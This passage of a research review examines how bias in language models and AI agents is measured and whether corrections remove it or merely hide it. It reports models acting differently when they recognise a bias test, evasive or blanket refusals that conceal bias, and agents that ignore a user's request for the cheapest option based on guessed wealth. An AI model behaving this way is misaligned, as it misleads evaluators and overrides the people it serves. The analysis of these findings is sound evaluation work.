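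Both results are correct, and a toy embedding with two numbers per word shows how. The first number is the word's position on a line from "he" (negative) to "she" (positive). The second reflects everything else about the sentences the word appears in.

| Word | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| receptionist | (0.5, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| captain | (−0.6, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
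| mechanic | (−0.5, 0.2) | (0, 0.2) |

After debiasing, words such as "nurse" no longer lean towards "he" or "she", as Bolukbasi and colleagues intended. But "nurse" still lies close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", because jobs that women usually hold appear in similar sentences, and the numbers representing each word still carry that information. A clustering program can therefore still group these jobs by the gender usually associated with them.

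Whether the leftover pattern does any harm depends on what people build on the embedding. A program that only compares words with "he" and "she" would no longer find a difference, but one that learns from past hiring decisions can use every number in the embedding. It could learn to favour words near "captain" and "mechanic", which would then act as a proxy for sex. The same worry applies to language models, because the concept erasure Karvonen and Marks used also moves a model's activations along a single direction for each attribute.

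### Judgments of people who write in dialect

For language models, the best-known evidence of hidden bias comes from Hofmann and colleagues, in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They adapted the matched guise technique, which sociolinguists devised in the 1960s. In the original, listeners rate recordings of a speaker saying the same thing in different accents. Hofmann and colleagues showed a model a text in African American English or in standard English, prompted it to describe the person who would say such a thing, and recorded the probability it gave to each of a list of adjectives. Where the two texts had the same meaning, the score for an adjective was:

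association = average over all pairs of texts of log(probability after the dialect text / probability after the standard text)

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect text and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect made no difference.

The study covered twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 (2019) to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The models' associations were more positive when the prompts named Black people openly than when they contained only the dialect. Those with the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that experimenters had ever recorded from people. In invented trials, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who spoke the dialect and 62.1% of those who spoke standard English. Training on human feedback widened the gap between the open and hidden associations,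 which suggests that it improved the ones testers could see and left the hidden ones largely unchanged.

Those models are out of date, and the design left the cause uncertain. African American English differs from standard English in both its speakers and its prestige, so a model biased against every low-prestige variety would have produced the same pattern. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University addressed this problem in a study they presented in October 2026, which Dalhousie News described in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The two Nigerian varieties help separate the effect of prestige from that of the speakers' identity, because Nigerians speak both but the varieties differ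 in prestige. The researchers had ten open-weight models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how strongly each model favoured words such as "reliable" or "shady". They concluded from more than half a million scored judgments that models still attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, interviewed Abdullah, who said that ordinary tests of a model's output will miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities of words and not in the finished text. If the probability of "unstable" rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, hardly any reply will change. The effect could be much larger in a tenant-screening tool that converts such probabilities into a score, or in a yes-or-no decision on a borderline applicant. Biased word probabilities can therefore suggest which decisions to test, but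 they don't prove that those decisions are biased until someone measures them.

A University of Washington study had models from Google and OpenAI score speakers in interviews and tests. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read from the same script. Lower scores are more serious for an applicant than a shift in adjectives, but they don't necessarily mean that debiasing hid a bias, since developers may never have tried to correct for accents. To show that debiasing hides a bias, researchers have to compare models with and without the correction, as Hofmann and colleagues did for human feedback.

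### Phrasing that women use more often

A person's writing can also suggest their sex, even without dialect. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters from a public collection of chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version contained hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely", all of which linguists have found to be more common among women. The other was direct and used "I" and "my". Human readers checked 60 of the rewrites and judged that 57 still asked for the same thing as the original.

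GPT-4 and smaller versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, all older models, then answered the requests. In general, replies to the phrasing associated with women used plainer words, were written at a lower grade level and were less formal. The differences were clearest for emails and job applications, and weakest for the resignation letters, of which there were only 27. Adding a man's or a woman's name to the request had almost no effect.

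Van Koevering and Field suggest that the models may be using phrasing as a proxy for sex. They found that a small Llama model stores information about names and phrasing in nearly the same place. But part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In one of their examples, a request that begins "Let's compose an email together" gets a reply that offers to help before introducing a draft. That is a sensible answer to someone who proposes working together, and it makes the reply less formal whether or not the model has inferred anything about the user.

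The researchers tested whether the models were only copying the user's style. Van Koevering told Human Resources Director (*AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, 2026) that such mirroring accounted for a third of the effect or less. But the underlying figure, at most 34%, is the share of the variation in a feature across *all* the replies that could be predicted from the same feature of the request. Replies also vary for many other reasons, such as what the email is about, so copying could explain little of the total variation and still explain much of the gap between the two versions.

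The plainer, more readable emails scored about the same as the others on politeness and on a measure of how confident and authoritative the writing sounds. But when the researchers had an AI judge which reply seemed more authoritative and competent, it usually chose the one written in response to phrasing associated with men.

When a user wants a formal cover letter but gets a less formal one because of how she writes, she may not care whether the model inferred her sex. More women than men write that way, and removing names and pronouns from the request won't help her. Asking for a formal letter might, but she has to know that she needs to ask.

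### Word associations with reasoning on and off

Psychologists faced a similar problem with people, who may not report their prejudices or may not know they have them. The most widely used test for such prejudices is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in which people sort words or faces into categories as fast as they can. They might press one key for both white faces and pleasant words in one round, then for both Black faces and pleasant words in another. Most people are faster with the first pairing, and psychologists have usually interpreted this difference as a sign of automatic associations that a person may not endorse.

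In 2025 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version for language models by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues. The model gets a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and has to write either "Ben" or "Julia" beside each one. The score is:

score = share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

A model that gives Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words scores 6/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.57. An even split scores about 0, and a complete reversal of the stereotype scores −1. Bai and colleagues tested eight models of the GPT-4 generation, which showed little bias on ordinary benchmarks. They found significant bias in the expected direction for 15 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The models' scores also correlated with how biased their decisions were.

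*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, with 50 runs for each of those 15 stereotypes. It examined what happens when a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as many current models do by default.

| Model | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
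|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most informative because it compares one model, Claude Opus 4.1, with its reasoning switched off and on, while OpenAI's figures come from two different models. Claude's weights are the same both times, so the association that appears without reasoning must still be in the model when reasoning lowers the score. In this case at least, reasoning overrides the stereotype while the model answers but does not remove it.

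A second experiment supports this reading. Some words have a neutral meaning but often appear with negative or positive ones, as "cause" does with "damage" and "restore" does with "peace". People and models pick up these associations from ordinary text, just as they pick up stereotypes. Reasoning did not weaken these associations as it had the social stereotypes, so it doesn't make Claude and o3 rely less on associations in general. They seem to detect when a task involves a stereotype and correct for it, probably as a result of post-training. Associations with skin tone hardly changed, though, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have so many other meanings that the models didn't treat the task as being about race.

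One argument for not worrying about these results is that the prompt asks for pairings without giving a reason to prefer one over another, so a model may treat it as a matching puzzle and supply the expected answers. A model can know that people associate Ben with careers without preferring Ben for a job. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 completed sentences with stereotypes, such as women being nurses and men surgeons, and then labelled its own completions "wrong".

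### Reasoning length in place of reaction time

Lee and Lai wanted a test closer to the human one, which measures how hard people find a pairing and not which pairing they choose. A language model has no useful reaction time, but a reasoning model produces a countable number of tokens (words or fragments of words) before it answers. Their study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026, uses that count instead. For the test of gender and careers it works like this:

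1. The prompt lists eight men's names, eight women's names, eight career words and eight family words, and says which category each list represents.
2. The prompt then gives a rule. In the compatible condition, the model must always sort men under career and women under family. In the incompatible condition, it must do the opposite.
3. The model receives one name, such as Steve, and has to choose "career" or "family" according to the rule.
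4. The researchers count the reasoning tokens the model used and compare the averages for the two conditions.

In the study's illustration, the model uses 64 reasoning tokens to sort Steve under career and 192 to sort him under family, though it follows the rule both times.

Lee and Lai ran ten such tests with twenty wordings of the request, sending 12,920 requests to each of the three commercial models, all from 2025. Three tests were about race, three about gender, one about age, and one about mental and physical illness. The other two paired flowers and insects, or musical instruments and weapons, with pleasant and unpleasant words. The table shows the number of tests in which each model reasoned for significantly longer in one condition.

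| Model | Longer when the rule defied the association | No clear difference | Longer when the rule fitted the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 0 | 7 |

On average, o3-mini used 53% more tokens when the rule contradicted the association. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used more tokens for contradictory rules in the tests of flowers, instruments and age, but it used fewer in every test of race and gender.

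Claude's reasoning suggests that it differed from the other models because it often recognised the test. It discussed whether the task was about bias in 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models whose reasoning the researchers could read, and it often mentioned the IAT by name. It also refused 21% of the requests, mostly when the rule fitted the stereotype, while OpenAI's o3-mini refused 6%, mostly when the rule defied the stereotype. Nearly all the refusals came from the race tests, and Lee and Lai left them out of the main comparison. Claude's reversed scores don't show that it had no such associations, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test for bias than when it is reading CVs.

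Discussing the results in *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) treats extra tokens as extra effort and compares the models' behaviour with that of people. But the extra effort is hard to read as prejudice, because in the test with flowers and insects all five models reasoned for longer when they had to put insects with pleasant words, which nobody considers discrimination. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in reasoning models more generally. A model makes a quick guess at the answer, and if its later reasoning contradicts the guess, it tends to keep reflecting for longer than necessary.

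A person who knows a stereotype and rejects it might also pause before sorting Steve under family. The token counts do show that the association survived post-training in at least four of the five models. In that sense it was not removed, though that may not be the most important sense. A model with no association between women and nursing would not know that most nurses are women, and it could hardly recognise the stereotype in someone else's writing. The association should not influence which applicant gets an interview, and this test doesn't measure whether it does.

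### What the human test measures

Psychologists disagree about the original test as well. Kyle LaFollette and colleagues reanalysed data from earlier studies. *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world’s most widely used* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the data covered 109,000 sessions on 39 topics. They used a statistical model that treats each possible answer as a runner in a race. A person can be slow because the runners are slow (the right answer doesn't come easily) or because the finish line is far away (the person wants to be more certain before pressing a key).

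Response caution, or how much evidence people need before they answer, was a central driver of scores on the Implicit Association Test. As Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* explains, this means two people can get the same score for different reasons. People tend to be especially careful with pairings that defy a stereotype, which makes them look more biased than they are. The researchers don't think their work invalidates the test. The abstract of *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, a preprint of the analysis, reports that caution was also the best predictor of the biases people openly admitted to, so it isn't just noise.

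The dispute weakens the analogy Lee and Lai rely on. If people are slow partly because they are being careful, the extra tokens from o3-mini may reflect care too, and a developer who trained the model to use fewer might make its decisions worse.

*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) tested how well such measures predict behaviour. It was a joint study of 2,114 white Americans by psychologists who disagreed about the question. The participants' own statements were far better predictors than the indirect measures. The statements explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour in the laboratory, and the indirect measures explained a further 2.5% or so. An effect that small could still matter across millions of decisions.

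Testers have less need to infer a model's behaviour from associations, because they can observe it making ten thousand decisions in an afternoon. Indirect tests are still useful for finding cues and groups that the direct tests left out, but when the two disagree, the model's decisions should count for more.

### Models that find bias everywhere

Prompting a model to avoid bias relies on its ability to recognise bias. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Model* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability on two standard benchmarks, using open models and a commercial GPT model. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023, was good at identifying bias in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, but it also labelled more than 90% of unbiased content as biased. A model that labels almost everything as biased will catch nearly all the real cases, so its success on those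 cases is little evidence that it understands bias.

Yang and colleagues also found that the way benchmarks pose questions often leads models to give evasive answers that ignore the facts. If the model in the earlier example of two people who share an office is told that the jogger has missed every deadline this year while the colleague in the wheelchair has met them all, "I can't tell who is more productive" is no longer the right answer, and it is unfair to the colleague in the wheelchair. A model that always answered this way would still get full marks on a test made up only of questions that the given facts don't settle.

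A model that declines to compare people hides any bias it has, because testers have nothing to measure, and the preference may reappear when a recruiter insists on a ranked list. Llama 2 is an old and weak model, and newer ones may be far better at telling biased text from unbiased. Developers can easily check this by including test questions whose correct answer matches a stereotype and others whose correct answer contradicts one.

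### Telling removal from concealment

A debiased model may still contain information about race or sex but never use it, so finding that information doesn't show that the model is still biased. If the usual test no longer finds a gap, the bias may have been removed or only hidden.

A tester can check whether debiasing removed bias or hid it by using a cue that played no part in the correction. Suppose a hiring model invites 60% of applicants with white-sounding names and 50% of equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. It shows the same 10-point gap in favor of applicants whose cover letters are in standard English over those whose letters have the same content in African American English. The developer then debiases the model using names alone, and the gap between names falls to zero. If the dialect gap also falls to zero, and the model still distinguishes strong applicants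 from weak ones, the correction has changed how the model responds to whatever the two cues have in common. If the dialect gap stays at 10 points, the correction has only changed how the model responds to names.

The tester should repeat the comparison with the model's reasoning switched off, and again with a prompt that doesn't allow the answer "I can't tell". If a gap returns under either condition, it had only been hidden. On the word association test, a gap returned when Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning was switched off.

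The college test by Karvonen and Marks came close to this design, because their concept erasure also weakened the models' response to a cue that wasn't used to build it. This is evidence of removal, at least for that decision and that cue. A dialect test on the edited models would show whether the edit also weakens their response to cues in the way people write.

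## Whether a correction holds in new settings

A firm that buys a corrected chatbot for hiring sales managers may later use it to advise on prices, write to customers in Hindi or book flights. Karvonen and Marks built their edit from short invented scenarios, and it still worked on real CVs. This is encouraging, but they tested it on only one kind of decision, in one language, and for two attributes. Other researchers have tried corrections and tests on new tasks, groups and languages, with less encouraging results.

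### Neurons behind a racial gap

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, looked for the parts of a model that produce racial bias and switched them off, a technique called pruning. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. In their main scenario, a user wants to buy something from a named seller and asks the model how much to offer. The model suggested lower offers to sellers with names like Jamal Washington than to sellers with names like Hunter Becker. The researchers measured the difference as:

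gap = (average offer for Black-sounding names − average offer for white-sounding names) / standard deviation of the offers

The gap averaged −0.59 across ten products chosen because their gaps were large. This means offers to sellers with Black-sounding names were lower by more than half of the usual variation in offers.

A neuron is one of the many small units whose outputs a model combines as it processes text. The researchers chose which to remove in four steps:

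1. Run the same prompt with many names, and score each neuron by how much it contributes to the model's later calculations.
2. Average the scores separately for Black-sounding and white-sounding names, and rank the neurons for each group.
3. Pick the neurons that are in the top 40% for Black-sounding names but not in the top 35% for white-sounding names.
4. Set the output of those neurons to zero.

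They then varied where they looked for the neurons, and always tested the result on the purchases.

| Source of the removed neurons | Average gap in purchases |
|---|---|
| None removed | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 |
| Services, leisure activities and finance | −0.37 |

Pruning neurons found with the same prompt removed the gap almost completely. Pruning those found with other products removed about two thirds of it, and pruning those found with other kinds of decision removed a little over a third. Ma and colleagues describe this last result as a transfer from financial decisions to commercial transactions, though they had pooled finance with two other subjects. At least 98% of the answers stayed within a plausible range each time, so the pruning did little damage to the model's ability to do the task.

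The team also tried removing attention heads, larger components that control how much each word draws on earlier ones. Removing heads chosen based on the other subjects made almost no difference, leaving a gap of −0.57.

Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context, and that it has no universal "bias neuron". They may overstate how context-specific it is. For the broader tests, they removed only neurons identified with all the other prompts, so they removed fewer. That could account for some of the lost benefit. The comparison would be cleaner if they removed the same number of neurons each time.

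This may also help explain why Karvonen and Marks had more success. They changed a model's estimate of race wherever it appeared, instead of searching for neurons shared by several tasks. They also used larger models, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Side effects on other biases

A correction aimed at one group can affect others, and some early evidence suggested that these side effects would be beneficial. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) found that the attention heads with the most influence on one bias in GPT-2 tended to influence other biases too, except religious bias. Removing a few heads might therefore reduce several biases at once.

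Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested this idea with four methods on ten open models. One method adds an instruction to the prompt, and another, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights. The other two subtract a bias direction from the activations, either at one layer or at the last five. The team used each method against bias about race, gender, religion and profession in turn and measured all four biases every time, for a total of 160 experiments and 640 measurements.

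The measurements came from StereoSet, a collection of short contexts that each have three possible continuations. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the model can prefer a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), its opposite (he is a teacher with a degree) or nonsense about dogs. The benchmark combines two results:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of items where the model ranks a relevant continuation above a nonsensical one. S is the percentage where it ranks the stereotype above its opposite, so 50 is ideal.

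The 2026 journal version of *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* reports that the score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of experiments, while scores for untargeted biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of measurements. In one experiment, a correction for race raised the model's preference for religious stereotypes by 23 percentage points, and in another it lowered that preference by almost 14 points.

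These figures exaggerate how often one bias replaces another, because the score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. Suppose a model starts with a coherence of 90 and prefers the stereotype 60% of the time. Its score is 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a correction removes the preference entirely but cuts coherence to 70, the score falls to 70. This drop is counted as harm even though the bias is gone. In nearly half of the experiments, the preference for stereotypes about untargeted groups fell.

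The religious results are also fragile because they come from 78 items. A 23-point rise means the model changed its preference on about 18 of them.

The models had between one and seven billion weights, and the methods were crude. Two of them set every activation to zero along the bias direction, much like the shortcut that Karvonen and Marks had rejected after early trials. The experiments therefore give developers a strong reason to check other biases after correcting one, but they don't establish the title's suggestion that every improvement must make something else worse.

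### Bedtime stories and pronoun puzzles

A corrected model's good benchmark score may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three short tests of gender bias with three realistic writing tasks in *Bias in Language Models*. One of the short tests asked whom "he" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. Lum and colleagues call the short tests "trick tests" because few people other than researchers would ask such questions. For the realistic tasks, models wrote descriptions of imaginary customers, exercises for people learning English, and bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job.

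The study used 40 occupations and measured bias in three ways, such as how often a character's sex matched the stereotype for the job. Of the three sizes of Llama 2 tested, the middle one looked least biased on all the short tests. In the realistic tasks, it was least biased in two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random would be expected to be least biased in three.

The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a developer who chose the best model for bedtime stories might not have the best one for language exercises. The study compared only three sizes of Llama 2, which is long out of date, but it still gives a reason to doubt that a benchmark score can replace a test of the actual task.

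A result can also depend on the evaluator. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, started with climate messages that language models had written from instructions that differed only in the audience's gender or age. One model rewrote messages to make the versions more alike, a second accepted the rewrites it judged successful, and a third, not involved in either step, rated the results.

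In the simplest version of this method, the independent model clearly confirmed three of the four improvements, and a second independent model confirmed all four. But the improvements were tiny, between 0.01 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, and Islam does not claim that a reader would notice them.

Edits aimed at a fixed formula did worse. The formula measured how forceful each message was by counting signs of agency, certainty and command. Rule-based edits cut the gap in forcefulness between the men's and women's versions from 0.73 to 0.31, but both independent models rated the pairs as more different than before. A developer who checked only the formula would have concluded that the edits worked. The formula ignores other differences between the versions, such as warmth.

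### Stereotypes in ten languages

Most of the tests so far were in English and concerned American groups. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Ukrainian. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing and so has an interest in finding faults, but they published their data and code.

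Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model filled in the rest. Other language models then recorded the character's remaining attributes. An association counted if it was statistically significant and at least twice as common as in the stories overall. The team asked 247 people in the UK to rate the associations from 1 to 5, and classed an association as harmful if its median rating was 4 or more.

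All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve gave Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often, and all of them put non-binary characters in the arts. Larger models did no better than small ones. Yet Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, scores 99.7% on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A model can therefore answer questions about stereotypes almost perfectly and still reproduce those stereotypes when it invents a character.

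The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories in English often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while the link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A company that tested its chatbot only in English would miss many of the stereotypes that customers see in other languages.

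Harmful associations appeared in English too, and their number varied only modestly between languages, so these results aren't evidence that corrections work in English and fail in translation. The count may be too low in other languages, since British raters won't recognise every insult that a reader in Cairo or Delhi would.

Not every association in the count is a mistake. For example, poor characters were often disabled, and disability and poverty go together in many countries. A novelist might reasonably want characters who reflect that, though readers could also reasonably object to meeting the same character again and again.

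The researchers also found that telling models not to use stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but encouraging them to write diverse and inclusive characters did not. Correcting models by asking them to judge their own work may be less reliable for some groups than for others, because the models rated stereotypes about income, education, religion and immigration as slightly less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful. Stereotypes involving income and education were among the most common.

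### Caste and gender in financial advice

Caste, a system of inherited social rank, affects jobs, marriage and wealth in India, but American bias tests rarely mention it. Indian policy classifies many disadvantaged people as Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes or Other Backward Classes, and everyone else as General. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) used these categories to test GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

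Mahajan asked for financial advice on behalf of invented people who differed in sex, caste, age, education and other respects, and collected 31,734 answers. The prompts didn't state how much money anyone had. GPT-4o had to estimate each person's wealth, income and savings, and then predict what these amounts would be after the person followed its advice.

The predicted total averaged 387,000 rupees for men, 47% more than the 264,000 for otherwise identical women. A few very large estimates inflate that difference, and the medians differed by 20%. The average prediction was 73,000 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes than for the General category, and about 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes. When Mahajan left caste out, GPT-4o gave estimates close to those for the General category, which is relatively privileged.

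Some of this could accurately reflect inequality in India, where women own less than men on average. But the advice seems to have differed as well. In a language model's comparison of the answers, women were more often told about saving, community groups and working from home, and men about investing and starting a business. A simple keyword count showed little difference in topics, so the answers differed more in emphasis than in subject.

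Naming the person's district probably didn't remedy the gap between men and women, although the average gap was 47% without a district and 8% with one. The profiles with a district covered only one age, while the others ranged from 18 to 70, and the gap grew with age. Mahajan would need to compare people of the same age, with and without a district, to show that the extra detail helped.

When GPT-4o considered American CVs in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests, any gap between the sexes favoured women. In the tests where it advised Indians about money, the gap favoured men. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to the country. But correcting the American result by pushing GPT-4o towards men could have made the Indian one worse.

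### Names in an agent's decisions

An AI agent acts on its conclusions, so a small bias in its reasoning could affect who gets a job or a loan. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether models treat people differently in hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. They varied only the names on invented profiles, to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and collected 7,909 decisions from three Claude models and Llama 3.1 8B.

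The team also varied how much the models behaved like agents. In some prompts, it asked for an immediate decision. In others, it told the model to reason first, to imagine a debate between two reviewers, or to say whether it needed more information. The gaps generally didn't grow from one version to the next, which suggests that acting as an agent didn't magnify bias. However, each test was a single request to a model, which never searched for anything or used a tool, so the study is weak evidence about agents that work through many steps.

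The researchers found a consistent difference between groups in four of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. All four were in hiring, and names that suggested white men scored lowest each time, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Karvonen and Marks found a difference in the same direction.

The researchers found bias in hiring but not in lending or triage. The bias may be specific to hiring, but they could more easily have missed a small effect in the other two tasks, because they used only 12 profiles for each, compared with 24 for hiring. Their prompts also lacked the realistic employer details that had produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

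An earlier draft had reported a much larger disparity because of a statistical mistake. The researchers had divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the gap between two runs of the same request. This is misleading because the highest and lowest of six results usually differ more than two results do, even by chance. For example, the highest and lowest of six fair dice differ by about 4.1 on average, compared with about 1.9 for two dice. For typical random noise, the researchers' comparison gives a ratio of 2.25 when there is no bias, close to the draft's figure of about 2.4. Anyone who tests many groups at once can make the same mistake.

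### Agents that spend according to wealth

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, studied agents that make choices for their own users. The team, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, ran about 325,000 experiments with 13 models. An agent could look up facts about its user or read the user's emails before recommending flights, health insurance or doctoral programmes from a fixed list of 200. All the users were called Alex and made the same requests, but some were wealthy and others were in financial trouble.

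Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users, though nobody had told the agents to consider what users could afford. The gap was largest for Claude Opus 4.8, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports a replication in which the older GPT-3.5 Turbo already recommended sponsored flights far more readily to wealthy users. The size of the booking site's commission had almost no effect on its recommendations.

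The team tried several corrections, which varied greatly in how well they worked:

- Blocking access to financial information removed most of the gap.
- Blocking other information usually didn't help. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see users' employment details, its insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because it relied more on the financial details it could still see.
- Asking for the cheapest flight reduced the gap to about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones.
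- Setting a maximum price in dollars almost closed the gap for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Whether this is discrimination depends on what the user wanted. If Alex says only that he has a meeting in Chicago, an assistant who knows that he is rich might sensibly suggest a more comfortable seat. A human travel agent would do the same, and Priyanshu and colleagues accept that wealthy users may prefer it. That defence fails if Alex asks for the cheapest flight and the agent chooses a more expensive one, because it has then disobeyed him based on a guess about his finances.

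Disobeying a rich traveller is a fault, but it isn't discrimination in the usual legal sense, since wealth is seldom a protected attribute. But wealth can be a proxy for one. In a country where one racial group is poorer than another, an agent that sorts users by wealth will also tend to show the two groups different options. The users in this study had no stated race, so the study can't measure the size of that effect.

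The greater worry may be about the users who were shown cheaper options, because tailoring is hard to defend when it hides a good option from someone who would have chosen it. The agents tended to recommend highly ranked doctoral programmes to wealthy applicants and fully funded ones to poorer applicants. Funding matters to a poor applicant, but an able one might want to know about both kinds of programme. Similarly, cheap insurance with a high deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes, could be a bad choice for someone who is poor and ill.

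Sellers could also exploit such tailoring. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes how an agent that closely imitates its customer can reveal to a seller how much that customer would pay. The seller might then charge a rich customer more and a poor one less, so it isn't clear that poorer people would be worse off.

### Corrections that carry over

The corrections that held up best in new settings acted directly on the information or choice that caused the skew. Karvonen and Marks's edit carried over even to college names because it acted on the model's estimate of race. Blocking financial details worked for both flights and insurance because the agents relied on those details in both. A price limit worked in most models because it left little room for interpretation.

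Corrections were less reliable when they targeted a substitute for the cause. Neurons chosen from other tasks only partly matched the ones that affected purchases, and a formula for forcefulness was a poor measure of all the ways two messages differed. Hiding a user's job still left the agent with access to information about the user's savings.

These studies used different models and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that making an attribute irrelevant to a decision is safer than pushing a model towards the group it had disfavoured. Such a push helps only while the model is still biased against that group, and the direction of GPT-4o's bias apparently changed. Making the attribute irrelevant works whichever group the bias favours, but a bank in India would need to build such an edit for caste and test it on its own customers' questions.

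## What removing bias would require in data, testing and law

To show that its adviser treats castes alike, the bank in India would have to define unequal advice, learn its customers' castes and collect enough answers to tell a real gap from chance. The recruiter's firm would have to do the same for sex, race and age. Neither has much reason to do this work unless outsiders can check the results and someone is held responsible for them, and both conditions depend largely on the law.

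### A harm and a standard for each use

People who test a system for bias need to know which harm they are looking for, and it isn't always obvious. Powles and Nissenbaum suggested that women of colour might prefer a facial recognition system that works poorly on them. In response to this kind of argument, Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, separates the question of whether anyone should use a technology from the question of whether it should work equally well for everyone. US police have wrongly arrested several Black men after faulty face matches. If the police are going to use the software anyway, Xiang argues, making it less accurate only produces more such arrests. A ban is hardly an issue for a camera that focuses on faces, because its owner wants it to find everyone in the family.

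In hiring, the harm is clearer, but the standard still needs a numerical limit. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb US regulators adopted in 1978, treats a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A chatbot that accepts 50% of men and 48% of women passes, because 48 is 96% of 50. One that accepts 4% of men and 2% of women fails, although the gap is also two percentage points. The recruiter's firm would therefore have to choose whether to limit the difference or the ratio. It would also have to list the reasons it accepts for a gap, such as a licence needed to do the job.

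### Knowing who belongs to which group

Comparing how a system treats Black and white applicants requires knowing each applicant's race. Privacy rules restrict this information for good reason, since people who reveal their race or religion can't be sure that nobody will use it against them.

Xiang's main example of the conflict is Diversity in Faces, a collection of photographs that IBM gathered from Flickr. IBM picked a varied set of faces and labelled their features so that researchers could check systems for bias. People sued IBM under an Illinois law that requires consent for the use of biometric data, such as measurements of a face, and also sued Microsoft and Google for using the collection. IBM withdrew the collection. ImageNet and COCO, two other large collections that included Flickr pictures of people, had been available for years without any lawsuits, and their researchers had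 not labelled faces to find bias.

Paying people to supply pictures or records with their consent avoids that problem, but it is slow and expensive. It also requires a list of groups. Census categories for ethnicity vary widely between countries, and some governments refuse to collect data on race at all, so the developer of a chatbot with users everywhere has no single list to use.

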